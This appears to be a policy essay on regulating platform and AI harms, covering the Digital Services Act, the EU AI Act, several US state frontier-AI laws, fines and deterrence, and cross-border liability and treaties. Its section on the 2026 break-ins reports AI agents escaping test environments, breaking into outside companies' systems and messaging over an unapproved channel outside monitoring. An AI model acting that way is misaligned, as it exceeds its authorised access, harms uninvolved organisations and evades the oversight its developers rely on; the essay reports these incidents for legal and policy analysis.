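The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, tries to reduce platform harm without waiting for anyone to sue. It places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including a yearly assessment of the systemic risks that their services and algorithms create. These risks cover the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Because the DSA's list includes harm to people who do not use the platform, the European Commission can act on damage to an election even if no individual voter could prove a loss.

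When the company finds a risk, it must take reasonable and effective measures against it, such as changing how its algorithm ranks posts. An independent auditor checks its compliance each year at the company's expense, and approved researchers can request data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be more than €12bn, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

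Actual fines have been much smaller. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach by early December 2026, and fines against only three companies: €550m for AliExpress, €200m for Temu and €120m for X. AliExpress and Temu are online shops, and the Commission's earlier preliminary findings against them concerned illegal products. The Commission fined X over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. None of the three fines seems to have been for a ranking algorithm's effects on users or public debate.

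The Commission has cases on those subjects, but they are slow. It opened proceedings over addictive design at Facebook and Instagram in May 2024 and reached a preliminary finding against Meta in July 2026. After the American settlement, 52 members of the European Parliament complained that US courts had obtained safeguards sooner. A Commission spokesperson replied that the American case had taken three years, while the Commission had reached the same preliminary conclusions in two (Eunews, 2026). His point about speed was fair, but Meta has to follow the settlement and can still contest the preliminary finding.

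The difficulty is clearer with elections. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after officials reported that bots had amplified a large disinformation campaign on TikTok. In *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*, Dumitrescu describes the investigation that the Commission opened that December. Almost two years later, the Commission had fined other companies but not TikTok, and even a large fine would come too late to restore the election.

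The threat of a fine has changed some products. In November 2026, Meta promised to let Europeans report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, drop a warning that they should consult a lawyer first, and let them explain why a deleted post was lawful. The Commission had told Meta a year earlier that its reporting system probably broke the law. The changes are a real improvement in how easily people can complain, but they don't show whether people see less harm.

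### Whether exposure to harm fell

The DSA took effect across the whole EU at once, so researchers have no unaffected European country to use as a comparison. No controlled study appears to show that it has reduced people's exposure to harm. The nearest evidence, on scam advertisements, is discouraging. In December 2026 the Commission said that Meta had identified scam advertisements as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, but that the risk had stayed largely the same. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) adds that some of the advertisements use AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures and falsely claim that an investment made them rich.

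Meta rejects the finding and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Both claims could be true, because removals and exposure will rise together if scammers use AI to produce advertisements faster than Meta removes them. To settle the dispute, the Commission would need to sample what users see each year. If the Commission is right, requiring a company to assess a risk does little until someone also forces it to reduce that risk.

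Germany's older Network Enforcement Act provides better evidence that binding rules can work. The law, which applied fully from 2018, required large platforms to delete plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50m. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that posts about refugees became less hateful after the law. Attacks on refugees also fell, and fell slightly more where more people had followed the far-right AfD party on Facebook.

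This benefited outsiders, since many of the refugees had no connection with the people who posted. The finding depends on the assumption that attacks would otherwise have followed similar trends in both kinds of place, which nobody can verify. The law also gave platforms a reason to delete lawful posts when in doubt. Still, it told platforms exactly what they had to do and by when, which the DSA's broader duties do not.

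### Which lessons apply to catastrophic risk

Researchers could evaluate the German law because the harm was frequent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule cuts the number of people injured each year from 10,000 to 5,000. The drop would be obvious within a year or two. If another rule halved the annual chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise only from 90% to 95%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence of whether the rule had worked, so regulators would have to judge it by smaller incidents and tests.

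Frequent harm also gave the American states their bargaining power. Thousands of living plaintiffs could sue, both sides could estimate a claim's value from early verdicts, and Meta could afford to pay. The states filed their federal case in 2023 and settled in 2026, roughly twenty years after Facebook opened to the general public. Children were using Meta's apps throughout that time. A society can survive such a delay when harm accumulates gradually, but a catastrophe might leave nobody alive to bring a suit, or a defendant that could pay only a tiny part of the damage.

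Several of the legal tools could still be useful. Lawmakers could require AI developers to admit auditors who report to the state, set fines as a share of turnover, or impose limits that tighten once rivals are bound by them. Meta accepted an independent auditor and conditional limits during a trial, when jurors were already hearing evidence of harm. A statute on catastrophic risk would have to impose its requirements before the harm occurred, while companies could still say that nothing had gone wrong.

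## Whether current AI safety laws reach catastrophic risk

The European Union and three American states have imposed duties on AI developers before any catastrophe. The EU's AI Act has covered the most capable models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has done so since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2026, California also enacted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

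These laws mostly require developers to write down their precautions, follow them and report what goes wrong. Only the EU's law gives officials an express power to take a dangerous model off the market, and none requires approval before release. The table shows the laws as of December 2026. Training size means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Who it covers | Large-scale harm | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Date of effect |
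|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society that can spread at scale | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement powers from August 2026 |
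| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500m | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn of property damage, in one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
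| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in California | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Emergency management agency, attorney general and private auditors | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
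| SB 813 (California) | AI auditors that want state designation | Not defined | Show expertise and independence; report yearly | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation | Agency must set criteria by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Not defined | Register and stay independent | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |

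### What counts as a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does at least one of the following: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evades the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois define the term in almost identical words.

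Human extinction would be large enough to meet the definition, and an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system would qualify as a cause. But the definition leaves out several disasters that could be just as large. If criminals closely direct a model while it shuts down a country's hospitals, the attack falls outside the definition because humans are supervising the model, even if thousands of patients die. The gradual disaster in Critch and Russell's "production web" would be hard to describe as a single incident. The state laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so they probably would not cover a permanent war fought with its autonomous weapons, which is Petit and De Cooman's example of an existernality.

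The threshold of 10^26 operations creates another gap. Tomašev and colleagues expect that a network of smaller models could do what none could do alone, and it could do so without any of them counting as a frontier model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the threshold every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The legislature conceded in the statute that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

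The AI Act uses a looser concept, systemic risk, which it defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike the states' definition, this one sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so it could cover a slow disaster or a cyberattack under human direction. This breadth creates uncertainty, because a company can't tell from the definition alone how much risk is too much.

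The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes the definition more concrete by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The first three resemble the American list. The AI Act also exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

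### What developers have to do

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and must assess and mitigate the risks it poses in the EU. The provider must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories decide in advance which risks are unacceptable, send the AI Office a report on each model before release and, in most cases, let outside experts test it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

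The American laws demand less. SB 53 requires a company with more than $500m in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the security of its models. Before it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement. The law does not directly order a developer to reduce any risk.

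This gives developers a reason to promise little. If a company promises to have outsiders test every model before release and then releases one untested, it has broken its framework and may owe $1m. A company that promised only to consider outside tests where appropriate could do the same and would probably have complied. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

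New York's wording is a little stricter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects. A vague framework might violate New York's law but satisfy California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act "as needed", a broad power that California's agency lacks. The department has regulated banks' cybersecurity for almost a decade, so it has more relevant experience than most state agencies.

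Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days. But the auditor judges only whether the developer has followed its framework and the act's other transparency rules, not whether the framework is adequate. The law firm Akerman compares this with securities law, which requires companies to disclose facts about an investment and leaves buyers to decide whether it is a good one. This approach is limited for an externality, because an investor can respond to an alarming report by not investing, while a bystander has no similar way to avoid an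 epidemic that a model helped someone start.

California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring developers of frontier models to use them. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, presents SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party safety assessments. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the state designate expert auditors but expressly does not require any developer to hire one. A developer that volunteers for an audit benefits because a court hearing a claim about its model must treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

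AB 1405 sets rules for auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report their misconduct to the state. Both laws would become much more useful if California copied the Illinois audit requirement, since California would already have a supply of supervised auditors.

### Models that stay inside the company

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, so a law that applied only at release would miss part of the danger. All three state laws cover internal use to some extent. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another schedule. California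 lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule, while in New York the state must agree to it.

These duties are real but limited. The state receives only a summary of the assessment, and SB 53 gives it no express power to inspect the model. The public normally sees neither document, because the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. A company must publish a report on each new model only when it makes the model available to others, so it could use a very capable model internally for a year without publishing one.

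The AI Act is less clear about models still in development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the act's preamble says providers should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, and signatories to the Code of Practice agree to start evaluating risks during development. The Commission could probably hold a company to its promises about a model it later sold in Europe, but it would have a much weaker case if the company never released the model.

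### Who can stop a release

Under SB 53, a company could publish a risk assessment that showed a serious danger from a model and release that model the same day. If the company had followed its own framework and told the truth, it would owe no penalty under the act, even if the model then killed 60 people. The victims' families could still sue, because the act leaves other legal remedies in place.

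New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in 2025. Its original RAISE Act would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In March 2026, before the act took effect, amendments replaced the whole text and dropped the prohibition.

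New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without filing a disclosure statement, but this requirement does not let them license models based on safety. The statement contains names, addresses, owners and contact details, and neither state can reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) sets the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, so a company that ignored the requirement for a year would owe $365,000, plus any unpaid fees.

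The EU AI Act goes further by letting the Commission demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act doesn't require a licence either, so these powers can't prevent harm that occurs on the day a model is released, and they work badly against a model that people have already downloaded.

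### Fines compared with harm

California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1m, one-thousandth of the $1bn in damage that makes a risk catastrophic under the state's definition. The $3m maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois is 0.3% of that damage. A company with $40bn in annual revenue takes in $1m about every 13 minutes. The AI Act allows a fine of 3% of turnover, which for the same company is $1.2bn.

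The comparison is slightly unfair to the states, because these fines punish broken promises and missing reports and are not meant to compensate anyone. California can fine a company for each violation, and a court might find several in one episode, but it would need to find 1,000 for the fines to reach $1bn. Even a fine of $1.2bn is only about 0.2% of the cost of the $500bn accident in the early-release example.

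A fine's deterrent effect depends on its amount multiplied by the chance that the company will have to pay it. The table uses invented figures for a company with $40bn in revenue that could save $50m by skipping a safety measure it had promised to take.

| | Maximum fine | Expected fine if the chance of detection is 10% | Expected fine if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1m | $100,000 | $1m |
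| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3m | $300,000 | $3m |
| European Union | $1.2bn | $120m | $1.2bn |

The American fines would not deter this company even if officials caught it every time. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of detection were above about 4%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the Commission's fines under the Digital Services Act have been far below it. If the Commission imposed $60m, a twentieth of the maximum, and the chance of detection were 10%, the expected fine would be $6m and the company would skip the measure.

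Detection therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. SB 53 relies on whistleblowers and on companies reporting themselves. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical risks if they report a catastrophic danger. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that these employees can sue over retaliation. Other employees, such as an engineer who finds a flaw by chance, must rely on California's general whistleblower law. An auditor with full access, as in Illinois, should raise the chance of detection considerably. An authority that can test models itself, as in the EU, could raise it more if it has enough skilled staff.

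The power to withdraw a model matters because a fine can be worth paying. In the early-release example, the developer gains $2bn. If it had $40bn in revenue and expected to pay the full EU fine, it would still gain $800m overall. But if the $2bn arrived evenly over a year and the Commission withdrew the model after three months, the developer would have earned only $500m and would lose $700m after the fine. Unlike a fine alone, withdrawal would also end the danger.

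Small developers face even less pressure, because California's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500m. A start-up that had raised $10bn but sold almost nothing would still have to report critical incidents, though the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The legislature wanted to spare small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

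### The break-ins of 2026

These laws were first seriously tested in the summer of 2026. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

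On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. None of these organisations had agreed to take part in the tests. An organisation affected in this way has to find out what the model accessed and secure its systems again, and it bears the cost unless someone compensates it. The harm was therefore a clear externality, though far short of a catastrophe.

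In July, SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. It requires a report to the state within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", which has four meanings:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
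4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

No published account of the Hugging Face attack mentions a death, an injury or $1bn of damage, so the first three kinds of reportable incident do not seem to apply. The fourth might, because the agents exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and a prosecutor could argue that this was a deceptive way of avoiding monitoring. OpenAI could answer that breaking out of a test environment is not the same as deceiving anyone. It is therefore uncertain whether California required OpenAI to report the best-known AI accident of the year.

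OpenAI itself seems to think the law should be clearer. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's request for tougher rules in a law it had opposed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would fill a serious gap, because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly may never face a deadline. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois have the same weakness, because they start when the developer learns enough to suspect an incident.

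SB 53 might still apply if OpenAI's published framework promised safeguards that the company failed to use during the tests. The attorney general could then seek up to $1m for each violation. The state could also penalise OpenAI for a materially false statement about how it was managing catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

European law was not much clearer. OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, under which a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days. But the exemption for testing before release may have covered the agents, and the Commission had no enforcement powers until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack.

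California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has so far relied on older law. The California Department of Justice opened a formal investigation in September and announced a subpoena at the start of October in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He argues that this created a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The allegations are unproven. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolation and monitoring.

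These older laws have an advantage over SB 53 because a court can order a defendant to stop a public nuisance or an unfair practice. Bonta may therefore win restrictions on how OpenAI tests its models that no frontier AI statute in the state provides. The disadvantage is that a court has to decide after the event what a careful developer would have done. If a statute had required secure test environments and continuous monitoring, OpenAI would have known its obligations beforehand.

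Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have been the original reason. By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have announced a fine over any of the break-ins or under any of the six laws in the table, and neither developer appeared to have announced compensation for the organisations its models entered.

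### Whether the laws do too little or too much

The case that current AI safety laws do too little about catastrophic risk is strong. Developers write their own safety standards, California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to check them, and the fines are trivial for companies that can afford to train frontier models. New York also weakened its law before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10m and $30m to $1m and $3m. The original penalties would not have deterred a company that saved $50m by breaking the law, but they would have mattered more to a developer with revenue just over $500m.

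Two bills in the New York State Senate would go further. One, also called *An Act to amend the general business law*, was introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the 2026 amendments. It would require the state to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028, so developers would no longer benefit from promising little. The other would have outside verifiers compare a developer's public statements about catastrophic risk with the verifiers' own findings, which would make false statements more likely to be detected. Neither bill would give the state power to stop a release.

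One argument that the laws do too much is that three states now have separate deadlines and forms for largely the same information. This is true, but the burden is smaller than it sounds because the states copied one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template. Even if a company with $500m in revenue employed 20 compliance staff at $300,000 each, it would spend $6m, or 1.2% of its revenue. For a company with $40bn in revenue, the same team would cost 0.015% of revenue.

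The laws are also meant to avoid duplicating federal rules. In California and New York, officials may let a developer meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois also expects an equivalent federal rule to require independent audits. Congress could make these provisions unnecessary by overriding the state laws altogether.

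A second criticism is that the rules are too vague. Hochul complained that New York's original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and a company might reasonably ask when a risk becomes "material". The amendments addressed much of her complaint by listing what a framework must contain. The remaining vagueness probably protects companies with weak frameworks more than it exposes careful companies to liability.

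The laws may also cost money without changing what the leading developers do. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. For them, the main change is that breaking a published promise is now unlawful. This has some value because a company can no longer quietly ignore its framework, but it can still openly weaken it. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force.

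Such rules have proved politically possible, at least in Illinois, despite fears to the contrary. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that SB 315 passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, with sponsors from both parties. But these votes are weak evidence of support for a licence, because a law that mainly requires disclosure is easier to agree on than one that could keep a profitable product off the market.

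Even a weak reporting law can help legislators write a better one if the reports contain the right incidents. California must start publishing anonymised yearly summaries of critical safety incidents in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. An empty first summary from California could mean either that 2026 was a safe year or that developers concluded that a break-in at another company did not meet any of the four definitions of a critical safety incident.

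## Whether national law can govern harm that crosses borders

California can require a developer in San Francisco to report an escaped model, but it has no power to inspect a foreign laboratory whose model might also harm people in Los Angeles. The laboratory's own government may not inspect it closely either. Suppose a safety rule would cost that country's developers $1bn and prevent $5bn of expected harm, $4.5bn of which would fall on foreigners. The rule would leave the world $4bn better off, but the country would pay $1bn to save itself $500m, and the foreigners who would benefit most have no vote there.

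### An illustration: two states and a shared danger

Suppose two states each decide whether to let their developers skip safety work. Unsafe development earns a state 30 and adds a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost each state 1,000. A state that allows it therefore takes on an expected loss of 20 from the disaster risk and imposes the same expected loss on the other state. The table gives State A's result first and State B's second.

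| | State B holds back | State B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 0, 0 | −20, +10 |
| State A goes ahead | +10, −20 | −10, −10 |

Going ahead leaves State A 10 better off whatever State B does, and State B is in the same position. Both therefore go ahead and end at −10, although both would have had 0 if neither had gone ahead. Each does so only because it ignores the expected loss of 20 it imposes on the other. The states are not competing for customers, unlike the two developers who considered pausing alone. A third state that develops no AI but would suffer the same disaster does worst, with an expected loss of 40 and no gain.

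An unenforced promise to hold back would not help, because each state would gain 10 by breaking it. A penalty would work if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeded 10. If inspectors found only one violation in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 100.

States rarely have a court above them that can impose such a penalty, but they can retaliate. If the choice recurs every year and each state holds back only while the other does, a state that cheats gains 10 a year until the other finds out and stops holding back too, and then loses 10 a year. Inspection makes cheating less attractive by shortening the profitable period. However, this retaliation also doubles the danger to everyone, and it is useless after a disaster that nobody survives.

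Two states would not need a treaty if each expected to lose more than it gained by going ahead. If each would lose 2,000 in the disaster, and going ahead added a 2% chance of it, a state that did so would expect to lose 40 to gain 30. It would hold back whatever the other did. Human extinction seems to be such a case, since a government would lose its own people along with everyone else's. But a government that put the added chance at 1% would expect to lose only 20 and would go ahead. So would one that accepted the 2% figure but valued the technology at 50 because it hoped for a military lead. With a danger of this kind, shared evidence about the risk may achieve more than penalties.

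### What international law requires

The leading case on cross-border harm concerns a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide damaged crops and forests in the state of Washington. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1941 the Trail Smelter tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada had already agreed to pay $350,000. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 and set limits on the smelter's future emissions. The smelter belonged to a private company, but Canada had agreed by treaty to answer for the damage.

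Courts and lawyers have since developed this into a duty of due diligence, under which a state must take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. A state that takes reasonable care has met this duty even if a disaster follows. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on a shared river, the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project in advance if the project may cause significant harm across the border.

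The International Law Commission, a United Nations (UN) body of legal experts, set out the duty in detail in 2001. Under its articles on preventing transboundary harm, states should authorise hazardous activities before they begin, assess the risk, and notify and consult the countries likely to suffer. The articles expressly cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, a category that fits AI well. But they cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. An engineered virus would probably qualify, but a cyberattack that travels as data might not. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, so they are binding only where they reflect customary law. In 2006 the Commission added non-binding principles under which states should make operators compensate foreign victims promptly, without proof of fault.

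A separate set of articles, on state responsibility, defines whose conduct counts as the state's. A private company's conduct generally counts only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its control, exercised public powers, or did something the state later adopted as its own. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The United States is not responsible for that agent merely because OpenAI is American. Australia would have to show that the American government had failed to take reasonable care, and no treaty defines reasonable supervision of AI testing.

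The American government could hardly claim ignorance of the danger now that developers have disclosed several break-ins. But Australia would still need a court to hear its case, and the International Court of Justice can do so only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. The duty to prevent harm is therefore much better established than any means of enforcing that duty in cases involving AI.

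### Tran's case for liability without borders

Victims could instead sue the developer, but this is harder when the developer is in another country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. Even this simple claim raises the questions of which country's courts should hear it and which country's law applies. In another example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The patients may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes them anything.

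Tran looks for solutions in fields that have faced similar problems. During the coronavirus pandemic, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines without making them prove fault, even in countries with weak courts. Nuclear power has the most developed system. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, liability for a nuclear accident is strict and falls only on the plant's operator. The courts of the country where the accident happened hear all the claims. Tran reports three layers of funding: at least €700m from private insurance, €500m from the state and €300m from the member states together.

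From these models Tran takes four principles for AI: strict liability, the channeling of all claims to a single party, pooled compensation funds, and risk-sharing between states. Tran deliberately does not design an institution, but the principles can be tested on the two-state example. If State A's developers had to compensate State B in full, going ahead would cost State A an expected 40 and earn it 30, so it would hold back. Full cross-border liability would thus solve the problem without laboratory inspections.

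A cap on payments would undo most of this. If State A's developers owed foreigners at most 150, the expected payment would be only 3, and State A would still gain 7 by going ahead. The Paris layers total €1.5bn, less than 0.5% of the harm in the early-release example. A fund of that size may compensate the victims of a modest accident, but it would hardly deter anyone from risking a catastrophe.

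Pooling can weaken deterrence further. If states paid into a fund according to their wealth, a reckless state would pay no more than an equally wealthy careful one. Tran raises a related concern, that public money would cover the losses while companies kept the profits, and notes that AI is less clearly a public good than vaccination. Basing contributions on risk would help, but someone would have to measure that risk. Friedman's plan to make rivals share the cost has the same difficulty.

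Tran is most doubtful about directing all claims to one party. A nuclear operator is large and runs the plant, while the AI company nearest to the victim may be a start-up that could never pay. This objection is serious for the medical chatbot but weaker for catastrophic harm from a frontier model, because the few companies that can train one have far more money than the start-ups that use it. A treaty could make the developers of frontier models liable for catastrophes and leave smaller claims to ordinary law. That would be harsh on a developer that had published a model and lost control of how people used it, but it would also discourage developers from publishing dangerous models.

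Liability also cannot reach a state that stays outside the treaty. The Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris Convention nor the UN's similar Vienna Convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, so foreign victims could not claim under either. Tran points out that China's nuclear operators are outside both conventions today, and expects rivalry between the United States and China to obstruct any agreement on AI. Tran also suggests that slow government responses to AI incidents may do less damage than slow responses to a pandemic or financial crisis. That is hard to reconcile with Tran's warning that AI could escalate a nuclear conflict, and it understates the case for state involvement.

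### What made earlier treaties enforceable

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It banned trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Members also gave poorer countries extra time and, from 1990, money to pay for the change. Every member of the UN eventually joined. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were becoming available. American officials had also estimated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States even if it acted alone. For its most important member, the treaty therefore resembled the version of the two-state example in which a state's own loss exceeds its gain.

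Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks their declarations with inspections, cameras, seals and environmental samples. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. This system works as well as it does because bombs need scarce materials that come from large plants and leave physical traces. It has also failed, both in Iraq, which hid a weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, and in North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

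| Treaty | Source of pressure | Why it worked | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Loss of trade for countries outside | Few producers; substitutes; help with costs | Access to advanced chips |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections, then possible sanctions | Scarce material that inspectors can measure | Inspections of large data centres |
| Paris and Vienna conventions | Compulsory cover and a single liable operator | States license every plant and can require proof of cover | Liability and insurance for frontier developers |

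Chips are the most promising equivalent to uranium, because few companies can make the most advanced ones and inspectors could find the large sites that use them, as they could under a national ban. But counting chips does not show what they are used for. Inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from a weather forecast or a permitted AI service without learning the operator's commercial or military secrets. Someone who steals a finished model can also copy it, which is impossible with uranium.

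New coolants could replace the old ones in refrigerators, but frontier AI also has no substitute yet, so a state that gave up the most capable models could not buy an equivalent elsewhere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a further drawback as a precedent, because it places the lightest obligations on the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. An AI treaty that exempted the United States and China would leave out the two countries whose developers most need inspection.

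### Proposals for an AI treaty

In a 2023 paper on the international governance of civilian AI, Robert Trager and colleagues borrow from the Montreal Protocol to propose an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if its own laws and regulators enforced minimum safety standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to them. This avoids sending foreign inspectors into private laboratories. Withholding chips would be much easier than enforcing the import ban, because customs officers would struggle to tell whether a shirt or an insurance policy involved uncertified AI.

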